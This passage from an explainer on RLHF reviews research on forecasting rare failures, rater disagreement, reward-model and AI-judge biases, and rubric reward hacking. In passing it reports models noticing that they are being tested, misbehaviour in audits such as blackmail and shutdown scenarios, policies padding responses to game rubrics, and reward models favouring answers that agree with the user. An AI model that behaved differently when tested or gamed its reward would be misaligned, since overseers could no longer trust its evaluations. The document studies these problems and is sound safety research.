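Developers want to find such gaps before users do, but an ordinary test has the same problem as the raters' sample. A test of 1,000 prompts will usually miss a failure that only one prompt in 100,000 provokes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability $p(x)$, the chance that a response to prompt $x$ shows the unwanted behavior. Many prompts that look harmless in one try have a small but positive $p(x)$.

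Their forecast concerns the most dangerous prompts. They convert each probability to a score, $\psi(x) = -\log(-\log p(x))$, and rely on a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of such scores approximately follows

$$\log P(\psi > t) \approx a\,t + b,$$

with $a$ negative. Setting the left side to $\log(1/n)$ gives the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, $-(\log n + b)/a$. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger $n$. In practical terms, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p$ for the worst prompt by the same factor.

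In an invented test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a failure, and one in 1,000 has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance. These chances are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the size of the exponent falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it reaches 2.25 at 10,000 prompts and 1.69 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should then cause the failure about once in 49 tries, although the test itself may not have produced a single failure.

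Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a test of 900 requests to forecast the worst-case probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the combinations of test and deployment size they tried, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A forecast that is too low can falsely reassure a developer. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is especially dangerous. For example, a million prompts with a one-in-a-million chance of failure each have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

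Jones and colleagues' experiments extrapolate by at most a factor of a thousand, while going from a test of 1,000 prompts to a day of ChatGPT traffic would require a factor of about four million. More important for this stage, the method assumes that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same distribution, so it can forecast rare inputs only if they occur in the test source. If the source contains no agents, long conversations or Burmese, a developer can't use the fitted line to learn about them. Jones and colleagues suggest collecting prompts from earlier use or a small beta test, but note that this does not account for changes over time.

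Related work tries to produce examples of rare failures to study. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for sampling the transcripts a model would probably write, given that they show a chosen behavior such as profanity or switching language. None of the earlier training methods it tests beats the simple baseline of sampling from the model until enough real examples turn up, then fine-tuning the model on them. But the baseline needs many samples when the behavior is rare, about 17,000 per example at a rate of 6 in 100,000. These methods, too, start from a fixed source of transcripts.

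In automated auditing, as Leike describes it, developers give an auditing agent, itself a language model, a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or an imminent shutdown. The agent tries to draw the model under test into misbehaving, and a third model judges the transcript. The auditor can invent situations that no user has sent yet, so its results don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. The results also depend on which scenarios somebody thought of, and the model may notice that it is being tested. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made the model much more likely to notice, and Leike reports that the final model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. He calls auditing very imperfect but still the best measure available.

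An audit can also lose its value once developers train on what it finds. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios like their blackmail test lowered the score on that test but did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. They consider such training risky because it makes the remaining misbehavior harder to detect.

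## When do the raters' own labels let a visible flaw pass?

Good coverage of prompts and responses helps only if the raters' labels penalize the flaw. A rater can see a bad answer and still produce a label that favors it or has no bearing on it.

Raters' labels can let a visible flaw pass in four ways. Raters may make random mistakes, for instance by reading too fast or clicking the wrong answer. They may disagree about whether something is a flaw. They may share a preference for the flawed response because it is longer, sounds more confident or agrees with the user. Or both responses may have the flaw, so neither choice counts against it.

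### What the reward model learns in each case

Suppose raters repeatedly compare a sound response with a flawed one, and a share $q$ of their labels favors the flawed one. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these labels best when it gives the sound response a probability of $1-q$ of winning. Its lead in the reward model's score is then

$$r_{\text{sound}}-r_{\text{flawed}}=\ln\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

If raters wrongly prefer the flawed version 5% of the time, the lead is ln 19, or 2.94. At 25%, it is ln 3, or 1.10. Random errors therefore shrink the lead, but it stays positive as long as raters do better than chance. If raters share a liking for the flaw, $q$ can rise above 50%. The lead then turns negative, and optimization will favor the flaw.

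| Labels | Share favoring the flawed response | Lead of the sound response | Lead if a majority of three raters decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare slips | 5% | 2.94 | 4.92 |
| Frequent slips | 25% | 1.10 | 1.69 |
| Even disagreement | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Shared liking for the flawed version | 75% | −1.10 | −1.69 |
| Flaw in both responses | no sound response to choose | undetermined | undetermined |

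Majority voting reduces errors from slips, because two of three independent raters seldom slip on the same pair. But when most raters prefer the flawed version, voting makes the labels worse. If 75% of raters prefer it, a majority of three will choose it 84% of the time.

Raters' slips alone rarely let a visible flaw pass, provided raters compare responses that have the flaw with responses that lack it often enough. If they mistakenly prefer the flawed response 25% of the time, it wins most of 25 comparisons only about three times in a thousand.

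Ordinary raters by definition mark down an easily visible flaw, but they can still prefer an answer that has one if the flaw comes with something they like more. If raters take off one point for flattery and add two for a warm tone, a warm, flattering answer beats a plain one 73% of the time. The raters' instructions can also lead them to prefer a flawed answer, as Ouyang and colleagues suspected had happened with the hedging about the pumpkin.

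There is direct evidence that raters share some preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, cite an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, cite earlier findings that raters favor long responses on average, but add that individuals often differ on this.

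### When both responses have the flaw

Write a response's score as $s + b f$, where $f$ is 1 if the response has the flaw and 0 if it does not. The number $b$ is the flaw's effect on the score, and $s$ covers everything else. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores,

$$(s_1-s_2)+b\,(f_1-f_2).$$

If both responses have the flaw, $f_1-f_2=0$ and $b$ drops out, so the labels fit equally well whether $b$ is −5, 0 or +5. This would have happened with the sock question if every sampled response had accepted the premise.

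A rater who has to choose between two equally absurd answers will choose on other grounds, such as length or formatting, and the reward model learns from that choice but learns nothing about the flaw. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, contrasts five-point scales that allow a tie with the eight-point scale behind early versions of Claude, which forced raters to pick a side.

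Some developers ask raters whether both answers are bad. Raters for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, a public set of more than 40,000 comparisons, could choose "Neither response is valid". But Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that they removed every sample for which even one rater chose it. That keeps unusable pairs out of the Bradley-Terry fit, but it also discards the only label that marked both answers as bad.

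Pairs in which neither response has the flaw are just as uninformative about it, because $f_1-f_2$ is again zero. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts compare long AI-written research reports. Before the experts saw any reports, human reviewers and an AI checker removed those with evident factual errors, disorganized citations or no coherent reasoning, and kept the two best for each question. The team wanted hard comparisons because obvious ones teach fine distinctions poorly. The experts' choices therefore provide little evidence against these easily visible flaws.

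When both responses in a comparison have a flaw, it enters training at the labeling stage. The simplest fix, however, is to change the sampling so that at least one response lacks the flaw.

### How often raters agree

Developers usually check labels by having several people judge the same pair. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, whom OpenAI had not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), on an early Anthropic assistant, reports a lower figure of about 63%, but this measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Anthropic chose those workers for the quality of their conversations with the model and did not filter them by agreement.

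Suppose raters disagree only because of independent slips, and each rater slips with probability $\varepsilon$. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2$. Under this assumption, 72.6% agreement implies a slip rate of 16%, and 63% agreement implies a slip rate of about 25%, which reduces the sound response's lead to about 1.1.

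HelpSteer3-Preference reports the most impressive recent figure for agreement between raters, a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89. On this measure, 0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and large differences count more than small ones. But Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair of responses, kept the three judgments closest to each other, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. This filter produces agreement by itself. With five raters and only two options, at least three always agree, even if all five choose at random.

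Raters agree much less in data without the filter. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets and found a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, a predecessor of HelpSteer3. The filtered kappa for a related dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, is 0.88, but its raters compared responses directly instead of scoring each one, so the filter may not account for the whole difference.

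Expertise does not guarantee agreement either. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalyzed MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of them, though this probably overstates how often they picked opposite winners, because raters could also call a tie. On 2,885 comparisons, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups still picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these, even though they are likely easier than the rest.

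The six models in the data ranked in the same order with either group's labels. Jha warns that reward models learn from individual comparisons and so may inherit the disagreement between the groups, but did not test this. A reward model also generalizes over many pairs, so random differences between the groups should partly cancel, but a consistent difference in their preferences would remain.

A developer can't tell from rater agreement, high or low, whether raters like a flaw or whether both answers share it. Raters who all like padding agree when they prefer padded answers, and raters who compare two equally flawed answers may agree on which is better written.

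### What raters disagree about

The slip rates above are based on the assumption that each disagreement contains a mistake. Zhang and colleagues tested this by reading disputed pairs, which they defined as pairs where raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset by cause, allowing several causes per pair.

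| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The remaining causes concern refusals, including whether the model should have refused and which of two refusals is better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rater error. The samples are small, and the three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (a kappa of about 0.6), but differences in style are the most common cause in both columns.

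The row on errors is the most relevant to visible flaws. If its shares hold for all disputed pairs, raters disagree at least partly because of an error in 5% to 6% of all comparisons in each dataset. Some raters may have missed an error that was hard to see, while others may have noticed it but given it less weight than the rest of the answer. The sorting doesn't separate these cases, so 5% to 6% is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of how often raters let an obvious error through.

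### One score for divided raters

A reward model gives each response a single score, however much the raters differ. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they had. They prove that when there is hidden context, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average share of raters who prefer a response to each of the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair comes up equally often.

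The Borda count, which comes from voting theory, can put a response first even though most raters prefer another to it. Suppose 60% of raters rank a concise answer first, a padded one second and a rambling one last. The other 40% like length so much that they rank the padded answer first, the rambling one second and the concise one last. The concise answer beats each of the others in 60% of labels, so its average win rate is 60%. The padded answer beats the concise one in only 40% of labels, but every rater prefers it to the rambling one, so its average is 70%. The best-fitting scores put the padded answer 0.3 points ahead. Without the rambling answer, the concise one would lead, so which responses a developer samples can decide whether the padding passes.

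The score also ignores how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. If 80% of labels favor leaving it out, that answer scores ln 4, or 1.39, higher. Yet if the information is worth ten points to each low-income student and minus one point to everyone else, including it would gain 1.2 points on average. The training misses this because a comparison records only which answer someone preferred. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns from such comparisons alone can always recover the average benefit. They also show that the ranking comes out right if hidden context adds the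 same kind of random noise to every response, as ordinary slips do.

They found a serious version of the problem in Anthropic's public preference data. Raters labeled one part of the data for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on the combined data isn't given information about which part each label came from. They had reward models score pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher in 4% of pairs, compared with 52% for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25% for a model trained on both. A harmful answer is an easily visible flaw, but each group of raters may have applied its own criterion well.

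As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. When they judged responses by the low end of that range, the best version scored the harmful response higher in 13% of pairs. On ordinary prompts, it picked the more helpful answer 66% of the time, about as often as before (68%).

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models don't signal a dispute by giving the two responses nearly equal scores. Using the gap between the scores to pick out pairs on which raters strongly disagreed worked slightly worse than guessing. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's did not help. The formula shrinks the gap when the labels for one pair are divided, but a reward model sees most pairs only once or a few times and has to estimate the gap from similar pairs. The AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested did no better.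 On MultiPref, it named a winner in 74% of disputed pairs and in 73% of pairs on which people agreed.

### Reversed labels and swapped choices

To measure the damage from wrong labels, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in the same Anthropic data, about 160,000 training pairs, and then trained reward models of two sizes. The better response's average lead in reward score fell by half when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

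The formula predicts something similar. Reversing a random share $\varepsilon$ of labels multiplies each pair's vote margin by $1-2\varepsilon$. For pairs with a weak preference, the preferred answer's lead in reward halves at $\varepsilon=25\%$. For pairs on which 95% of raters agree, it halves at 15%. The larger model held up somewhat better than the formula predicts.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons reflected little of the damage. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and random errors leave that mostly unchanged. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads did more harm than reversing a random 30%. When Wu did this, the trained models' average lead nearly vanished, while reversing the 30% with the largest leads did much less damage. These results are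 averages over all pairs, so a flaw that appears in only a few clear-cut pairs could still lose its whole penalty if raters mislabeled them.

Wu also tested whether people notice when someone swaps their choice. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. Immediately after each of four choices, Wu showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had chosen it and asked them to explain why. They objected in only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the rejected response, which said that Lucifer is a planet, this participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

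This shows that a written justification is a poor check on a label, but not that raters miss obvious flaws when they choose. The swap came after the choice, when participants no longer saw the two responses side by side. Many pairs were also close, and participants matched the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time. In about a third of the swaps, their explanations fit the response they had originally chosen.

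Better evidence of slips comes from people who judge the same thing twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two datasets for such cases. One rater scored a response that merely repeated the user's prompt at 1 out of 100 once and 47 another time. Another gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In the second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were, including pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of these pairs. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

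Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that these inconsistencies lean in one direction. The less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If so, some apparent slips act like a shared preference, and collecting more labels will not average them out. The scale may explain part of the pattern, though, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

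### Raters under strain

Fatigue or distress could also turn slips into a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters who work for long periods under stressful conditions may come to reward different things, for example more emotionally intense responses. They write the probability that the training data favor one response as an average over the raters' states:

$$\bar p(y\succ y'\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y\mid s)-r(x,y'\mid s)\big)\big],$$

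where $s$ is the rater's state. Suppose that rested raters prefer a flawed response 5% of the time and strained raters 75% of the time. If each group supplies half the labels, the flawed response gets 40% of them, and the sound one still leads by 0.41 points. Once strained raters supply more than about 64%, the lead reverses. Agreement checks may not catch this, because people who work under the same conditions can shift together.

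The numbers here are invented, and the effect is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five testable predictions, an audit procedure and a plan for a pilot study, but no results. They note that most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and little from comparisons of ordinary responses. Outsiders will find the idea hard to test, because preference datasets usually do not record how long a rater had been working or what they had already read.

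### Is disagreement an error at all?

Many researchers object to treating disagreement between raters as noise. According to *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement can reflect real differences in interpretation, and Davani and colleagues later showed that majority voting can erase important differences between annotators. Zhang and colleagues' sorting of disagreements supports these researchers when raters differ over length, formatting or taste.

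Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the meaning of disagreement among raters depends on their role. If raters apply the developers' standards to new cases on their behalf, the developers can treat disagreement as noise and overrule raters who get a case wrong. If raters provide evidence about facts, their agreement is a sign that they are right. If they represent the public, or provide evidence about what the public believes, there is no reason to expect agreement, and the developers want to know how opinions vary.

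On this view, if raters disagree about whether a response merely repeats the prompt, someone has made an error, but disagreement about whether 50 words are better than 350 usually involves no error. Most disputes over easily visible flaws are of the first kind, because by definition ordinary raters mark such flaws down. But the objection doesn't make the labels any safer. Where disagreement is informative, reducing the labels to a single score loses that information, and a failing that matters greatly to a minority can pass, as with the Pell Grant. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some labels reflect neither an error nor a preference, because nobody has a settled opinion on whether one greeting deserves a 10 or a 100. They suggest excluding such labels or giving them less weight.

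Coyne recommends splitting the raters' task into separate questions and deciding what role the raters play in each. There is some evidence that splitting the task reduces disagreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When raters judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, so they still disagreed on about a third of the pairs.

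## How can a reward model misjudge what raters judge correctly?

A reward model can misjudge a flaw even when raters mark it down every time, because comparisons don't record the raters' reasons. A winning response is usually better in several ways, so a scoring rule that rewards only one of them can still fit most of the labels.

### A worked example

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, each with a longer and a shorter one, and always choose the more complete answer. In 80 pairs, that is the longer one. In the other 20, the longer answer is padded and leaves something out, so they choose the shorter one. All 100 labels are correct, and the raters never choose a padded answer.

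A reward model that could judge completeness perfectly would have no use for length. But if it recognizes the more complete answer in only 75% of pairs, whatever their lengths, then length helps it predict the raters' choices. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores add ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to the longer answer and ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, to the one that looks more complete to the model. When a padded answer is paired with a short, complete one, the padded answer therefore scores 0.29 higher even if the model correctly recognizes that it is less complete. As a result, the model scores the padded answer higher in all 20 pairs in which the raters rejected it.

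A reward model that judges completeness more accurately does less harm. If it is right in 85% of pairs, looking more complete adds 1.73 to an answer's score. When the reward model judges the pair correctly, the short answer wins by 0.34, compared with 1.73 without the length bonus.

When several rules fit the raters' comparisons, the rule a reward model learns depends partly on the language model it was built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They scored every word in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Among their ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models averaged five words about relationships, such as "Love", and none about individual achievement. The Llama-based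 models averaged 3.7 words about relationships and 2.3 about individual achievement, such as "Freedom".

To rule out differences in the data, researchers trained reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical comparisons and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training, then persisted until about 100,000 comparisons. At that point, a similar gap still separated Qwen-based models from the other two. The experiment shows that the pretrained model's habits shape the score where raters' choices provide little information. It doesn't show a reward model missing a visible flaw, because raters weren't asked for their own answers and neither love nor freedom is a flaw.

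### Changing one feature at a time

To find out whether a reward model rewards length itself or the quality that comes with it, researchers change only one feature of a response, then have both people and the reward model compare the two versions. If both prefer the edited version, the preference may have come from the labels. Only a disagreement between them is evidence of an error in reward modeling.

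*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared four reward models with human raters on length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o exaggerated it in a response and then rewrote the result without it, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, disagreed with the raters' majority on 39.4% of pairs.

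The disagreement was clearest for length and jargon. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while the majority of raters did so in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, presumably because it came with other qualities. The reward models' 47.5% is much closer to that figure than to the 20.9% for raters judging jargon by itself, as we would expect from the worked example.

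Raters also preferred lists. The reward models preferred the list version in 89.5% of pairs and conflicted with the raters on only about 13%, so if lists are a flaw, it probably entered at labeling. It is harder to tell where flattery entered. Overall, the reward models preferred the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but they conflicted with the majority of raters on 40.6% of pairs. Part of that conflict may come from disagreement among the raters, because the reported agreement rates imply that all three agreed on only about a fifth of the flattery pairs. On vagueness, the reward models conflicted with the majority on more than half of the pairs, but the raters there were three of the researchers judging answers about their own field, so ordinary raters may not see that flaw.

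Later reward models often make the opposite error on length and score long answers too low. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared incorrect answers to grade-school math questions with correct ones, which were either at their normal length (171 words on average) or padded to 477 words. An older reward model favored the padded answers. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, gave the padded answers lower scores and more often ranked the incorrect answer above the correct one when the correct one was padded.

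The same tests revealed two other errors. When a correct answer began by admitting uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model could otherwise get right, it favored the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

Fein and colleagues measured the reward models against correct answers and collected no human judgments. A rater would probably reject a wrong answer to a school math problem whatever its length, so the length result is fairly good evidence that this flaw enters with the reward model. The results on confidence and agreement with the user are less certain, since raters may themselves reward confidence, and earlier evidence suggests that they favor responses that agree with the user.

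### Searching for biases nobody suspected

A feature-editing test finds only the biases that someone thought to test. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose features that might raise the reward, based on sampled responses and their scores. Other models rewrote responses to add or remove each feature. The search kept features that raised the reward but made responses less appealing to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stood in for human judgment. It then generated variations on those features and repeated the process.

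They ran the search on a reward model from the developer Skywork that led RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. Of the 17 candidate biases in the final test, 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and Claude. When users asked for help with common unethical behavior, the reward model gave higher scores to responses that described the mistakes that get people caught. When users asked for its opinion on politics, it gave higher scores to text with three spaces between words. The search found the spacing bias by accident. One sampled response contained a typo, so the language model proposed spelling errors as a feature, and its later variations led to spacing.

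The spacing bias is strong evidence of an error at this stage, although no raters took part, because it's hard to imagine people preferring triple-spaced prose. The researchers found that adding invented details about made-up events raised the reward by 2.5 points, while Claude preferred such responses only 16% of the time. Raters might not have done better, because someone who doesn't know that an event is made up can't tell that its details are too. The researchers also caution that a language model may never learn to exploit a bias like triple spacing, since it rarely produces triple-spaced text.

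*RewardExplainer* (2026) used a stricter filter. It sampled 50 comparisons per reward model and generated possible explanations for the model's choices. It kept an explanation as a possible bias only if the model had contradicted the human choice and editing the responses in both directions confirmed the effect. Requiring disagreement with the human choice makes this search better suited to finding errors at this stage than one that relies on an AI judge.

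In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI trained a language model to write rubrics that would lead an AI judge to the same verdicts as OpenAI's own reward models. One of these reward models had learned from people similar to ChatGPT's users. Its rubric's preferences include "taking the user's premise as valid rather than questioning it", a confident tone, and concrete output even with minor inaccuracies. Training on such a reward would encourage a model to answer a question like "Why do people eat socks after meditating?" without challenging the premise.

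The rubrics don't show whether the reward model learned its raters' preferences accurately or inaccurately. The researchers suspect some of both, since people may like a confident answer and the reward model may then overvalue confidence. A second example looks more like a labeling problem, because a reward model for web pages preferred an attractive page with broken buttons after its raters had compared pages on their looks.

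### Why a good average can hide a blind spot

On held-out comparisons, the reward model in the worked example would be right 80% of the time, although it scores every padded answer too high. If its developer removed only the length bonus, the model's accuracy on the same mix of pairs would fall to 75%, because length is a useful clue on the other 80 pairs.

After Fein and colleagues corrected the length bias in their five reward models, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, so the benchmark showed no improvement.

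Rare flaws have even less effect on the average. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes RewardBench 2 as 1,865 cases on topics such as factuality, math and safety. In 1,763 of them, covering all but one subset, the reward model must pick the best of four responses. For a model with 70% accuracy on these cases, the standard error of the score is about 1.1 percentage points. If a flaw decides one case in 200 and the model gets all of those wrong, its score drops by only about 0.35 points. Skywork's model could therefore lead the benchmark while rewarding triple spaces.

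The benchmarks are still useful, and newer ones test for some of these biases. Wang and colleagues, who built HelpSteer3-Preference, consider the original RewardBench no longer relevant for the strongest models because it contains artifacts and top scores had passed 95% by 2025. They recommend RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model notices small differences in content and isn't swayed by differences in style. The best reward model at the time scored 70.1% on it overall and 56.1% on its hard subset, where guessing would give 50%. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that a high score is necessary for good RLHF training but doesn't guarantee it.

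None of these averages shows whether raters would have made the same mistakes. To show that, a benchmark would need human judgments on pairs that isolate a single feature, as in the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, and a separate score for each feature.

### AI judges

Some rewards are based on an AI judge, a model that compares responses in place of people. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that such a reward inherits the judge's blind spots. Telling the judge to ignore padding may therefore not be enough, even though it can follow instructions and explain its verdict.

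Flattery is the best-documented case, because Bharadwaj and colleagues also gave their pairs to AI judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%. The AI judges differed from the raters on flattery more than the reward models did.

Judges have changed since then. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the same bias tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. They counted how many more verdicts changed when they added a cue than when they sent the same prompt twice. Swapping the order of the responses changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts for the two older judges, but at most 6 for any newer one. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, whereas all five newer judges penalized it, even when the padded answer was better. This resembles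 the overcorrection in newer reward models.

The newer judges reacted as strongly as the older ones to emotional tone and citations. Typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing text, did too. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, such as cheerful or angry, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Both kinds of judge tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, so one kind may not catch the other's mistakes.

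It's unclear how many of these changes are errors, because Lukassen and colleagues collected no human verdicts. Raters might also mark down an angry answer, and the rewriting may have made some answers less clear. The citations were invented, so a judge may be right to mark an answer down for them.

The direction of a bias also varies between models of the same period. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges favored responses padded with filler, Claude tended to disfavor them, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. But all of them usually preferred the longer response when the shorter one had been cut off. A developer who switches judges may therefore replace one error with the opposite error.

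A cue can affect training even if it doesn't change the verdict. On four of the tests, a typical typed decision model gave the same verdict but shifted its probability by more than 10 percentage points on 19% to 24% of prompts. A developer who uses that probability as a reward trains the policy on the shifted value.

### Rubrics

Rubrics replace the reward model's hidden rule with a written one, so in principle anyone can check it for missing criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways they can fail. The AI verifier may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves out something that matters. A stronger verifier helps only with the first problem.

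Shan and Shao describe a case of the second kind. In one set of rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that check whether a response contains something, such as a particular medical fact. A policy can meet more of these criteria by making more claims, and it loses little if some of the added claims are wrong or irrelevant. After training, the rubric verifier preferred the new policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the old one on 78.4%. Some criteria required safety advice, and a standard disclaimer satisfied them.

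This is the same padding problem, except that people can see the cause here by reading the rubric. The evidence that the responses actually got worse comes from AI judges, and newer judges tend to penalize length too much, so some of the 78.4% may reflect the judges' bias.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the verifier's own errors by grading each response twice, once with the verifier used in training and once with a stronger model from another family. It counts the criteria that only the training verifier marks as satisfied. This measure can't reveal a missing criterion, because both graders use the same list. *RubricArmor* instead tries to repair the rubric before training begins.

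### What the remedies fixed

The most direct remedy is to add comparisons that separate the feature from the quality it accompanies. In the worked example, adding 60 pairs in which a concise answer beats a padded one would bring the longer answers' record to 80 wins and 80 losses, and the length bonus would disappear. Adding 100 such pairs instead would bring the record to 80 wins and 120 losses, and the reward model would take 0.41 points off the longer answer. Adding too many correctly judged pairs can therefore cause the kind of overcorrection Fein and colleagues found.

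Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this remedy with synthetic pairs. They took comparisons in which neither response had the feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the response people had rejected, so the pairs needed no new labels. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often the reward models chose it | Change in conflicts with raters | 95% interval for the change in conflicts |
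|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The treatment clearly reduced the conflicts over vagueness and jargon. It also made the reward models choose the longer version less often, but its effect on conflicts over length is too uncertain to call an improvement. Conflicts over flattery and lists may have become slightly worse. The reward models had not favored either feature more than the raters did, so teaching them to dislike these features moved them away from the raters' judgments. A developer therefore needs to know what raters think of a feature by itself before adding such pairs. Average scores on the original RewardBench hardly changed.

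Adding ordinary data also helps, but slowly. Christian and colleagues needed 100,000 comparisons to close the gap between Gemma and Llama on only two kinds of values, and a reward model can inherit many other leanings from its pretrained model.

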